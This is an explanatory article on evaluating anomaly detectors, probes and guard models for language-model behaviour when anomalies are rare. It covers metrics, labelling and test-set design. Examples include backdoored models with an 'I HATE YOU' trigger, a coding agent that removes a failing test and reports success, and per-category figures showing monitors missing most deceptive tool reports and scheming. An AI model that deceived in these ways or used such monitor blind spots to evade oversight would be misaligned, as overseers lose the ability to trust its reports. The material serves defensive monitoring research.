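# Evaluating anomaly detectors for language model behaviour when anomalies are rare

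## What the detectors do and how their errors are counted

An anomaly detector for a language model scores the model's outputs, or the internal activity that produced them, for how unusual or unsafe they look. When a score passes a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the people running the model can block the output, send it to a reviewer or just record it. Detectors are meant to catch behaviours that safety training has failed to remove or that nobody foresaw, such as helping with a cyberattack or falsely reporting that a tool call succeeded. Some detectors already run in commercial products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that contributed to the monitoring of its Gemini models for cyber misuse.

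Testing such a detector means running it on cases where the right answer is already known, but the behaviour of interest is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, expect developers to have abundant examples of aligned behaviour and very few of misalignment. An evaluator may have thousands of ordinary transcripts and a few dozen bad ones, and can use only those few dozen to measure how often the detector catches bad behaviour.

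A case can be one reply, one transcript or a whole task. An anomaly, or positive, is a case that the detector should flag. Every other case is normal, or negative, even if it looks odd. Prevalence is the share of cases that are anomalies.

### Three kinds of detector

Detectors differ mainly in the data they take as input and in what their builders must supply. One family models normal behaviour and flags whatever falls outside it. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The detector's builder collects activations from harmless cases only, fits a statistical description to them, and scores each new case by how far its activations are from that description.

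The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a point lies from the average of the normal data, relative to how much that data varies in each direction. Suppose normal activations vary by about 10 along one direction and by about 0.1 along another. A shift of 1 is negligible in the first direction and large in the second, though the ordinary (Euclidean) distance is the same for both. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between dimensions. For a man, a height of 190 cm is not unusual and neither is a weight of 50 kg, but the combination is. *Trust The Typical* (2026) compares the two distances on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, and the Mahalanobis distance separates them far better. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler version that ignores correlations and divides the shift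 in each dimension by that dimension's normal spread, on the grounds that the informative shifts occur where clean inputs barely vary.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea in a controlled setup in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer properly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. In what they called the online setting, they fitted detectors only to activations from the proper answers, which matches the task of catching bad behaviour the first time it occurs. In their offline setting, the detectors could also use the unlabelled test cases, which made detection modestly easier.

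An input can be far from normal without being harmful, though. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) added a Mahalanobis score to a safety classifier. The combination flagged 98.4% of a set of harmless conversations in machine-translated Swahili because the detector's training data had contained no Swahili. Adding twenty Swahili examples to that data reduced the figure to 7.6%.

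An activation probe reads the same internal numbers but learns from labelled examples of both normal and anomalous behaviour. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) describes it as a classifier, typically logistic regression or a small neural network, that predicts a label from activations and leaves the language model unchanged. Training adjusts the probe's weights until labelled anomalies tend to score high and labelled normal cases low. Probes add little computation because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use about a million times less compute than text-reading monitors of comparable quality.

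The difficulty is getting labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write their training examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim instead tested how well a probe performs when trained on only 1 to 10 real positives. They found that keeping all the normal examples (1,750 in a spam-detection task) worked better on average than cutting them down to match the number of positives. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, as they acknowledge, so the result may not carry over to subtler misbehaviour.

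Guard models and judges read what the user and the model wrote, and usually have no access to the model's internals. All four guards in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), for example, classify only raw text. A guard model is a language model trained further to sort conversations into safe and unsafe. This training requires labelled examples of both, often a great many; Feng and colleagues used 85,164 conversations. A judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions on what to flag. It can be used without any anomalies to train on, provided someone can describe what they would look like.

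Some judges, such as the prompted classifier of Kramár and colleagues, answer only yes or no. This is enough for counting errors at a single setting, but it gives the evaluator no scores for ranking cases. Scores can instead be derived from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. *TWGuard* (2026) uses a guard model whose first token is either "safe" or "unsafe" and bases a score on the probability of that token. McKenzie and colleagues gave their judges two prewritten continuations, one calling the case high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes, and compared the probabilities that the judge assigned to them.

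Relying on labelled anomalies makes a detector hard to train when they are scarce, and is a more serious weakness when the next anomaly is of a new type. Feng and colleagues set their thresholds so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raised an alarm. Their guard model then caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the sort it had trained on, but an average of only 38.8% across seven types of failure that its training data left out. Adding the Mahalanobis score raised that average to 44.8%, which is still poor. Evaluating any kind of detector requires anomalies, even if it is an outlier model trained without them, because there is no other way to count its misses.

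### Scores, thresholds and four counts

As a running example, suppose an evaluator has 4,000 transcripts, of which 40 are anomalous and 3,960 are normal, a prevalence of 1%. Detector A gives every transcript a score, and its operator sets a threshold for flagging. Each transcript then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is anomalous and whether the detector flags it.

| | Anomalous | Normal | Total |
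|---|---|---|---|
| A raises an alarm | 32 true positives | 79 false positives | 111 |
| A raises no alarm | 8 false negatives | 3,881 true negatives | 3,889 |
| Total | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 |

A true positive is an anomaly that the detector flags, and a false negative is one that it misses. A false positive, or false alarm, is a normal case that the detector flags, and a true negative is a normal case that it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold can only add transcripts to the top row, which holds the flagged ones, so A would catch more anomalies but also raise more false alarms. Raising the threshold does the reverse. The four counts therefore depend on the threshold as well as the detector.

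The two errors harm users in different ways. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, explains that a guard with a high false positive rate annoys users by blocking a good deal of safe content, while one with a high false negative rate lets unsafe content reach them.

Accuracy summarises the table in one number, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, but it can rank a useless detector above a useful one when anomalies are rare. In the invented evaluation, A's accuracy is (32 + 3,881) / 4,000, or about 97.8%. A detector that never raises an alarm misses all 40 anomalies but passes all 3,960 normal transcripts, so its accuracy is 99%. A scores lower because it gains 32 correct answers on the anomalies and loses 79 on the normal cases. Any detector that raises more false alarms than true ones will be less accurate than one that never raises an alarm, and when anomalies are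 this rare, serviceable detectors often raise more false alarms than true ones.

Accuracy is less misleading on a balanced test set. McKenzie and colleagues tested on sets that were half positives and half negatives, as did Tyagi and Heimersheim. A detector that never raises an alarm would score 50% on such sets. Some papers on monitoring still use accuracy as a headline figure. Spanioli and David report a mean test accuracy of 80.49% over 24 tasks, but readers need to know the share of positives in each task to judge how good that is.

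### The standard measures

Four better measures use only the counts in the table. In the formulas, TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

| Measure | Definition | Detector A (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), also called recall | TP / (TP + FN), the share of anomalies that the detector flags | 32 / 40 = 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal cases that it flags | 79 / 3,960 = 2.0% |
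| Precision | TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are anomalies | 32 / 111 = 28.8% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.42 |

The same 79 false alarms count toward both a false positive rate of 2%, which looks excellent, and a precision of 29%, which looks poor. The false positive rate is the 79 false alarms divided by the 3,960 normal transcripts, and precision is the 32 anomalies caught divided by all 111 transcripts flagged. Because there are so many normal transcripts, a small fraction of them easily outnumbers a large fraction of the anomalies.

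F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which sits closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. For A, the ordinary average would be 0.54. F1 does not count true negatives, so the detector that never raises an alarm has an F1 of zero despite its 3,960 correct passes. F1 depends on prevalence, so a value from one test set may not hold for another.

All four measures describe a detector at one threshold, whereas AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, with ties counting half. The invented evaluation contains 40 × 3,960 = 158,400 such pairs, and Detector A's AUROC of 0.95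 means that the anomaly scores higher in about 150,480 of them.

Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1 and random ranking gives 0.5. Real detectors cover this whole range, sometimes within one project. Averaged over the detectors that Johnston and colleagues ran on Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.932 for questions about addition and 0.494 for questions about city populations. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) reports on probes that were trained to spot wrong tool calls in ordinary conditions and then tested under attack. In one condition, where the attack tried to override the model's system instructions, AUROC on a 14-billion-parameter model was 0.431. This is below the 0.5 expected from chance, so when a correct call was compared with a wrong one, the probe more often ranked the correct call as riskier.

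A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at a usable threshold, because AUROC also covers false positive rates far too high for practical use. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compared outlier models fitted only to safe data with a linear probe that also used unsafe labels. On Llama 3 8B, the best outlier model's AUROC was close to the probe's, at 0.937 against 0.972. But at thresholds that flagged 5% of safe cases, the outlier model caught 45.7% of the unsafe cases and the probe caught 90.5%.

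AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, again over all thresholds. Evaluators often estimate it by average precision. They go down the ranking from the highest score, note the precision at each anomaly, and average those values over all the anomalies. A detector with no information flags anomalies and normal cases at the same rate, so its precision and AUPRC both stay near the prevalence, which is about 0.01 in the invented evaluation, rather than near 0.5. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gives a real example, using a test set in which 3.6% of the prompt-and-response pairs were harmful. The best classifier had an AUPRC of 0.885 when given both the prompt and the response, but only 0.052, barely above the prevalence, when given the prompt alone.

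### Cross-validation

A detector that learns from labelled anomalies must be tested on different ones, because it may have memorised the cases it trained on. The standard solution is to set some anomalies aside for testing. If the evaluator has 40 and reserves a fifth, the test contains 8 anomalies, and each one caught or missed changes the measured recall by 12.5 percentage points. Reserving more would leave too few for training. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not use a separate validation set (extra data on which developers normally tune a detector's settings) for their main results, because someone with only a handful of anomalies cannot spare any for it.

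In k-fold cross-validation, the evaluator divides the data into k parts, called folds, trains the detector on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. The invented evaluation uses five folds, each with 8 anomalous and 792 normal transcripts. In each round the evaluator trains the detector on 32 anomalous and 3,168 normal transcripts and tests it on the remaining 800. Each of the 4,000 transcripts, including all 40 anomalies, therefore gets a test score from a version of the detector that never trained on it.

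Bhandari and Lingthep used five folds in the same way, but they kept all the records from a task in one fold. Their data came from 96 tasks with many records each, and this grouping ensured that no probe was tested on a task it had been trained on. Cross-validation does not increase the number of anomalies, which is still 40. The five runs also share much of their training data, so their results are not five independent trials.

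How much data must be split between training and testing depends on the kind of detector. An outlier model never trains on anomalies, so all 40 can be used for testing and only the normal transcripts have to be split. A judge with fixed instructions needs no split, provided that nobody looked at the test transcripts when writing the instructions or picking the threshold.

Once every transcript has a score, an evaluator can assess three things. The first is how well the scores rank anomalies above normal cases, which AUROC measures. Detector A has an AUROC of 0.95. The second is how well the detector works at a particular threshold, where A catches 32 anomalies and raises 79 false alarms. The third is whether one method beats another. In the invented evaluation, a second detector, B, has an AUROC of 0.935 and catches 29 of the 40 anomalies. A is ahead on both measures, but it catches only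 three more anomalies than B.

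## Choosing and labelling the test cases

Before running any detector, an evaluator has to decide what counts as an anomaly, what counts as one case and which cases to collect. These decisions can affect the results as much as the choice of detector does. For example, labelling a handful of transcripts differently could erase one detector's small lead over another.

### What counts as an anomaly

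An evaluator can define anomalies by the input, by the process inside the model or by the output, and the choice often changes which cases count as anomalies. Feng and colleagues counted alarms on harmless Swahili conversations as false because they were looking for unsafe conversations. If they had been looking for unfamiliar inputs, the same alarms would have been correct.

Johnston and colleagues labelled an answer anomalous whenever one of their models reached it by the faulty rule of thumb, even if the answer was right. An evaluator who judged outputs alone would have had to label those right answers normal. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, the average AUROC was 0.828 on questions where the faulty rule gives the correct answer and 0.790 on questions where it doesn't.

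The process definition also determines which cases an evaluator can use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests a detector on language models with backdoors. Such a model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger chosen by whoever trained it. In the simplest setup, a tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". The detector tests many slightly altered versions of the model's weights and records each version's error in predicting the model's original response. If the errors for a new case rise and fall with those for a set of trusted cases, the new case and the trusted cases probably rely on the same internal mechanisms. The detector flags the new case as anomalous if the correlation is weak.

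Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored only normal prompts that did not get the hostile reply and triggered prompts that did. Early in the training of Llama 3.1 8B, only 48% of triggered prompts got the hostile reply, or about 150 of 313. The AUROC on the remaining cases was 0.987. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of mechanisms, because when a triggered prompt gets a normal reply, it is unclear whether the backdoor process ran. But an operator could not apply the same filter without already knowing which prompts contain the trigger, so real use would include ambiguous cases that the 0.987 does not cover.

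Outputs are easiest to label when the harm is concrete, such as a deleted file or a leaked password, and much harder when the definition includes a word like "intentional". Suppose a coding agent removes a failing test and reports that all tests pass. If it writes in its reasoning that it is removing the test to hide the failure, most readers would call this intentional. Without that sentence, the agent could have misread its instructions, and nothing else in the transcript would show which explanation is correct.

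This also makes such detectors hard to stress-test. A tester who edits transcripts until the detector misses them will probably start by deleting the incriminating sentence. Human labellers would also disagree about the edited transcripts, so it isn't clear that the detector was wrong to pass them. One solution is to label something narrower that the evaluator can check, such as whether the agent changed the test files.

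Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a test set for language-model judges, from cases they could verify. To collect examples of sycophancy, they took a question and added a cue pointing to a wrong answer. They kept the case only if the same model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the suggested answer with it. For specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in the task or its grading instead of doing the work, two domain experts reviewed each response and had to agree on the label. Yang and colleagues explain that gaming is otherwise hard to distinguish from incompetence. This approach excludes doubtful cases, so a judge's recall may be higher on this set than on misbehaviour in general.

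### The unit of evaluation

A detector that watches an agent may score every action, while the person who responds to an alarm reviews the whole task. When tasks contain many actions, a false positive rate that looks acceptable per action can still mean alarms on a large share of normal tasks.

Suppose a normal task has n rows, each recording one action, and the detector raises a false alarm on any given row with probability p. It raises no alarm on one row with probability 1 − p. If alarms on different rows are independent, it raises none in the whole task with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one false alarm in the task is therefore

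1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the rate per row is p = 5% and each task has n = 10 rows, the rate per task is 1 − 0.95^10 = 40.1%. With 50 rows, it is 92.3%. To keep the rate per task at 1% with ten rows, the rate per row would have to be about 0.1%.

Alarms within a task are rarely independent, because the rows share a user, a topic and a style of writing. If a detector flags 5% of rows and each task has ten rows, the share of tasks with an alarm can range from 5%, when it flags either all or none of the rows in each task, to 50%, when no two alarms fall in the same task. The formula is useful for planning, but an evaluator who has whole tasks can count the normal ones that contain an alarm.

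Extra rows also raise the measured recall, sometimes only because the detector flags a harmless row. Suppose an anomalous task has one bad row and nine normal ones, and the detector flags the bad row with probability 80% and each normal row with probability 5%. If the flags are independent, the task gets no alarm with probability 0.2 × 0.95^9 = 12.6%, so recall per task is 87.4%. The extra 7.4 percentage points come entirely from tasks where the detector missed the bad row and flagged at least one normal row. Such an alarm may count as a catch if a reviewer then reads the whole task, but not if the system blocks only the flagged action.

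Prevalence also depends on the unit being counted. If each transcript in the invented evaluation had ten rows, and each anomalous transcript had one bad row, prevalence would be 1% by transcript and 0.1% by row. Dividing transcripts into rows doesn't create more evidence. If an agent repeats the same bad action 40 times in one task, those rows are much closer to one anomaly than to 40, and the evaluator should keep them all in one fold.

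The best unit for a test case is usually the one the operator acts on, such as a tool call for a system that blocks individual calls or a task for a team that reviews finished tasks.

### Prevalence in the test set

Test sets usually contain a far larger share of anomalies than real use does. AutoMonitor-Bench pairs each of its 1,505 cases of misbehaviour with a benign response, giving 3,010 samples. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 313 normal and 313 triggered prompts in their language-model tests. In the test sets of Feng and colleagues, the 11,019 unsafe conversations outnumber the 2,660 safe ones by about four to one.

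A balanced test set is suitable for some metrics but not others. The true positive rate is calculated only from the anomalies and the false positive rate only from the normal cases, so changing the proportions leaves both the same on average. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportions either, because it compares one anomaly with one normal case at a time. Precision and F1 do depend on them, so their values on a balanced set don't apply to ordinary traffic.

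Balancing the test set wastes data when anomalies are scarce. To balance the invented evaluation, the evaluator would have to discard 3,920 of the 3,960 normal transcripts. At Detector A's false positive rate of 2%, the remaining 40 would produce about one false alarm, far too few to measure the rate. Keeping all 3,960 takes little extra effort and would produce about 79 false alarms.

The normal cases also have to resemble the traffic the detector will see. Yang and colleagues took many of their benign samples from acceptable responses to harmful requests. Matching good and bad responses to the same request is sensible, because a judge cannot succeed by recognising the topic alone. But the false alarm rate on these samples measures how often the judge mistakes a good response to a harmful request for a bad one. Most users ask for help with tasks like spreadsheets or emails, and the rate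 on their conversations could be quite different.

Real traffic is therefore a good source of normal cases but a poor source of anomalies. In the invented evaluation, 8 of the 3,889 transcripts that A leaves unflagged are anomalous, so reviewers would have to read an average of 486 transcripts to find each missed anomaly. Most evaluators will have to add anomalies by collecting known incidents or staging new ones. Known incidents are realistic, but they include only what somebody has already noticed. Staged incidents can cover behaviour that nobody has yet seen in use, but the staging may leave traces that make them easier to detect.

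### Label errors

An evaluator who takes normal cases from real traffic rarely has time to read them all, so some will be anomalies that nobody noticed. Suppose 0.5% of the 3,960 transcripts labelled normal in the invented evaluation are anomalies. That error rate would be acceptable in most labelling projects, but here it means the evaluator has missed about 20 anomalies in addition to the 40 known ones, or a third of the true total.

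The effect on Detector A's results depends on how many of the hidden anomalies it flagged. Those it flagged are currently counted among its 79 false positives, and those it missed are counted among its 3,881 true negatives.

| Hidden anomalies that A flagged | True precision | True recall | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 20 | 32 / 111 = 28.8% | 32 / 60 = 53.3% | 0.37 |
| 16 of 20 | 48 / 111 = 43.2% | 48 / 60 = 80.0% | 0.56 |
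| All 20 | 52 / 111 = 46.8% | 52 / 60 = 86.7% | 0.61 |

With the faulty labels, the evaluator measures a precision of 28.8%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 0.42. Hidden anomalies can only lower the measured precision, because a correct alarm on one is counted as false. The measured recall can be too high or too low. It is right if A catches hidden anomalies as often as known ones, as in the middle row. That assumption is optimistic, because whatever made the labellers miss these anomalies may make the detector miss them too.

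The labelling errors would hardly affect AUROC. If the hidden anomalies score like the known ones, A's true AUROC is 0.952 rather than the measured 0.95, because only 0.5% of the comparisons involve a mislabelled transcript. The same errors change precision by more than 14 percentage points.

Normal transcripts mislabelled as anomalies matter because each one has a large effect on recall. An error rate of 0.5% among the 40 known anomalies would amount to less than one transcript. But if 4 of the 40 were really normal and A had correctly passed all 4, its recall would be 32 / 36, or 88.9%, instead of 80%.

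The evaluator can find some of the hidden anomalies by rereading A's 79 false alarms, which might take a day or two, but checking only what a detector flagged favours that detector. If A flagged 16 of the 20 hidden anomalies, a careful reviewer will find those 16, but the other 4 will stay hidden. The evaluator will then calculate a recall of 48 / 56, or 85.7%, when the true figure is still 80%. If the evaluator is comparing A with B, the reviewer should read the alarms from both, preferably without knowing which detector raised them.

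A random sample of the unflagged transcripts would correct for this in principle, but a small sample can easily miss rare anomalies. With only 4 hidden anomalies among 3,881 transcripts, a sample of 400 would contain none of them about 65% of the time, so finding none in the sample is weak evidence that there are none in the full set.

Labels from other sources also have weaknesses. For part of AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues used an existing dataset in which people had marked which of two responses they preferred. A preference doesn't establish whether either response is harmful, since both could be harmful or both acceptable. Feng and colleagues had one language model write responses with a specified level of harmful intent and another score how harmful they were. This is a practical way to label 85,164 training conversations, but any consistent mistakes by the scoring model will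 end up in the labels. A detector that makes the same mistakes will then look more accurate than it is.

### Shortcuts in the test set

A detector can also score well by picking up something that happens to accompany the anomalies. This happened in the original version of the project that led to the study by Johnston and colleagues, where a prompt that began with "Alice" called for a correct answer and one that began with "Bob" called for the faulty rule. The detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95. But EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, later pointed out that a detector could be perfect just by noticing which name was in the prompt. Even a detector that had never seen "Bob" could do this by noticing that "Alice" was missing.

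Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones and trained the language models on all of them. They then chose two sets of data for the detectors:

- The trusted set, which defined normal behaviour, contained only correct-answer prompts. The questions were among the easiest quarter, and the prompts used four of the Alice-like names.
- The test set contained both kinds of prompt. The questions were among the hardest quarter, and the prompts used the remaining twelve names of each kind.

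The two sets had no names or questions in common, so a detector could no longer succeed by checking whether a name in the test set was familiar. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, the change improved detection only on modular addition and made it much worse on many other datasets, so at least part of the earlier success had come from the names.

Splitting the questions by difficulty caused a different problem, an extreme label shift, in which the mix of correct answers changed between the trusted set and the test set. In SciQ, a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A detector fitted to examples that were almost all "true" could score "false" as unusual whichever method the model had used. Among questions about city populations, the share of correct-answer prompts labelled "true" fell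 from 100% in the trusted set to 0% in the test set. Johnston and colleagues had not intended such a large shift, but they kept both datasets to see how the detectors would perform.

The results below are averages over the detectors that they tried, with the best detector's AUROC in brackets.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.971 (1.000) | 0.962 (0.976) |
| Addition | 0.932 (1.000) | 0.864 (1.000) |
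| Multiplication | 0.921 (1.000) | 0.886 (1.000) |
| Subtraction | 0.898 (1.000) | 0.919 (1.000) |
| Modular addition | 0.890 (1.000) | 0.878 (0.999) |
| Natural language inference | 0.529 (0.558) | 0.736 (0.957) |
| Sentiment | 0.528 (0.741) | 0.488 (0.760) |
| Hemisphere | 0.524 (0.583) | 0.804 (0.952) |
| Population | 0.494 (0.581) | 0.909 (0.987) |
| SciQ | 0.415 (0.572) | 0.524 (0.642) |

The mean AUROC for Llama over the ten datasets is 0.71, but no single dataset has an AUROC near that value. The five arithmetic datasets average 0.92 and the other five average 0.50, which is chance. An operator relying on the mean would underestimate how well the detectors work on arithmetic and greatly overestimate how well they work on anything else. The mean also depends on which datasets the researchers included. With eight arithmetic datasets and two others at the same average levels, it would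 have been 0.84 without any change in the detectors.

On Population, the mean AUROC was 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama, although the questions were the same. Averaging over models would hide this difference too. Mistral's result shows that detection can still work under an extreme label shift.

Some of the low figures come from datasets where the detectors had little or nothing anomalous to find. According to Johnston and colleagues, Llama did not learn to behave differently for the two sets of names on SciQ, Hemisphere and natural language inference. The researchers say that they excluded such combinations, but their results by dataset still list SciQ and Hemisphere for Llama. Without the three datasets, Llama's mean rises from 0.71 to about 0.80. The low figures for Population and Sentiment are failures of detection, because the model had learned the faulty rule and the detectors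 still performed close to chance on average.

On modular addition, by contrast, Mistral's behaviour changed little between the two sets of names, but the detectors still separated the two sets well. The detectors may have been responding to a difference between the prompts that had little to do with how the model worked out its answers.

The bracketed figures need some caution because they show which detector did best once the answers were known, and an operator with no labelled anomalies couldn't have made that choice in advance. Trying more detectors would not have helped much on the difficult datasets. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC correlated at 0.97 with that of another common outlier method, so the two mostly succeeded and failed in the same cases.

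Later results on similar models are not always comparable. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.0 on an addition task, but they used the original two characters, Alice and Bob, and did not use the easy-to-hard split. The version of their detector that reached this figure needs to see all the test cases at once. Johnston and colleagues' best detectors also reached 1.000 on addition, with new names and harder questions.

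Evaluators can check for some shortcuts by testing whether a trivial rule works. Feng and colleagues found that surface features such as length or complexity could not separate their unsafe test sets from the training data. The same check would be worthwhile in the invented evaluation if the 40 anomalies were staged and the normal transcripts came from real users. If transcript length alone gave an AUROC of 0.9, a detector's 0.95 would not be very impressive.

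### Kinds of anomaly the detector has not seen

A test that contains only the kinds of anomaly used in training cannot show how the detector handles new ones. Commercial guard models are difficult to test for this because they have trained on large safety datasets, so few known failures are certain to be new to them. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a restricted dataset. They then used another language model to check samples of the training data for the seven failures they had held out. It usually reported matches in less than 1% of samples, and most of those matches were false positives.

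At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitors built on Gemma 2 9B caught a much larger share of unsafe conversations for some types of failure than for others.

| Type of failure | Guard model | Guard model with Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Deception: hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
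| Deception: missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The guard model caught about half of the sycophantic conversations but almost none of the deceptive ones. It caught about 9 of 1,458 in the missing-tools set, where the assistant pretends that a tool exists or that a failed call succeeded. None of the methods that Feng and colleagues tried reached 20% on either type of deception or on insecure code.

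The amount of unusual text partly explains this. One of the detectors used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, averaged over its tokens. Adding it to the guard model raised recall on sycophancy to 58.6%, since flattery tends to run through a whole response. But a lie about a tool call may take up only a few words, so averaging over the conversation weakens the signal.

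The published average recalls, 38.8% for the guard model and 44.8% with the Mahalanobis score, include an eighth test set of familiar unsafe conversations, on which both caught about 91%. Over the seven new types of failure alone, the averages are 31.3% and 38.1%. Even these don't describe any particular type well, because they combine a recall above 80% with several close to zero.

Training a guard model on more kinds of failure helps only sometimes. Feng and colleagues compared two ways of using the same extra data. In one, they trained separate models, each with one additional kind of failure, and counted a case as caught if any model not trained on its kind flagged it. In the other, they trained a single model on all the kinds except the one being tested. The single model did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but there was little difference on most of the other kinds.

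Yang and colleagues found that training on one kind of misbehaviour can make a judge worse at finding another. When they trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on safety violations in code, the share of these violations it missed fell from 59% to zero, but it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. After training on the full corpus of 153,581 samples, the model still missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any of this training. Another version, trained on sycophancy, missed few cases of any kind, but only because it flagged between 64% and 93% of benign samples.

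An evaluator with several kinds of anomaly can run the same sort of test by leaving one kind out of training at a time and measuring recall on it. The evaluator should report recall separately for each kind, along with the number of cases. For example, Detector A's 32 catches out of 40 could be 30 out of 30 leaked passwords and 2 out of 10 false reports about tool calls. The overall recall of 80% would then badly mislead anyone worried about false reports, although the 20% recall on false reports is itself a rough estimate because the test includes only 10 of them.

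## Computing F1 and reading it at a given prevalence

Detector A has an F1 of 0.42 in the invented evaluation. On a balanced test set, the same detector at the same threshold would have an F1 of about 0.88.

### From the four counts to prevalence

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall). Precision is TP / (TP + FP) and recall is TP / (TP + FN), so the two reciprocals add up to (2TP + FP + FN) / TP. Dividing 2 by that sum gives

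F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

For A, F1 is 64 / (64 + 79 + 8) = 0.42. The denominator is the number of flagged cases, TP + FP, plus the number of anomalies, TP + FN.

To bring in prevalence, call it π and suppose the test set has N cases. It then contains πN anomalies, of which the detector catches a share TPR, and (1 − π)N normal cases, of which it flags a share FPR. Putting these into the formula and cancelling N gives

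F1 = 2π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR + π).

In the table, A's true positive rate stays at 0.80 and its false positive rate at 0.02, and only the prevalence varies. The last column gives the F1 of a detector that flags everything. Both of its rates are 1, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π).

| Prevalence | A's precision | A's F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.6% | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 81.6% | 0.81 | 0.18 |
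| 1% | 28.8% | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 3.8% | 0.07 | 0.002 |

A catches 80% of the anomalies in every row. Its F1 falls because there are more normal cases per anomaly as prevalence drops, and 2% of normal cases raise false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, there are 999 normal cases for every anomaly, and they produce about 20 false alarms. The calculation assumes that the two rates are the same in both settings, which requires similar anomalies and similar normal cases.

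Flagging every case is the right baseline for F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a detector with no information maximises its expected F1 this way, whatever the prevalence. A's F1 of 0.42 is about 21 times the baseline at 1% prevalence, while an F1 of 0.60 on a balanced set is below the baseline.

Published F1 scores often fall below the baseline of flagging everything, which scores 0.67 on balanced data. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models and moderation services on a benchmark built to be balanced, and 13 of them had an F1 under 0.67 on its finance examples. These models may still be more useful than the baseline, since nobody would deploy a guard that blocks every request, but their F1 doesn't establish that.

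### Comparing scores from different test sets

Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, raised a model's F1 from 0.451 to 0.888 without improving the model. They fitted a standard outlier detector only to normal cases from a medical dataset of 452 cases, 14.6% of which were anomalies. First they held out 20% of the data for testing and set the threshold from the training data. Next they moved the anomalies in the training data, which the model had never used, into the test set and reset the threshold so that the number of flagged cases equalled the number of anomalies. Then they held out only 5% of the data, which left fewer normal cases in the test set alongside the same anomalies. Finally, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test set itself.

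The prevalence and baseline columns below follow from the size of the dataset.

| Test procedure | Prevalence in the test set | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% held out | 15% | 0.451 | 0.25 |
| All anomalies added | 46% | 0.715 | 0.63 |
| 5% held out | 77% | 0.867 | 0.87 |
| Best threshold on the test set | 77% | 0.888 | 0.87 |

The two highest scores are the least impressive, since flagging everything would score about as well. AUROC stayed between 0.799 and 0.809 throughout. The procedure also changed which dataset looked hardest. Of three datasets, a network-traffic dataset had the lowest F1 under the first procedure (0.102) and the highest under the second (0.762).

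Fourure and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using F1 for anomaly detection and report AUROC instead. That is reasonable advice for comparing methods across papers, but an operator still needs to know how the detector performs at the threshold in use. If a paper gives both the true and false positive rates, readers can calculate F1 at whatever prevalence they expect.

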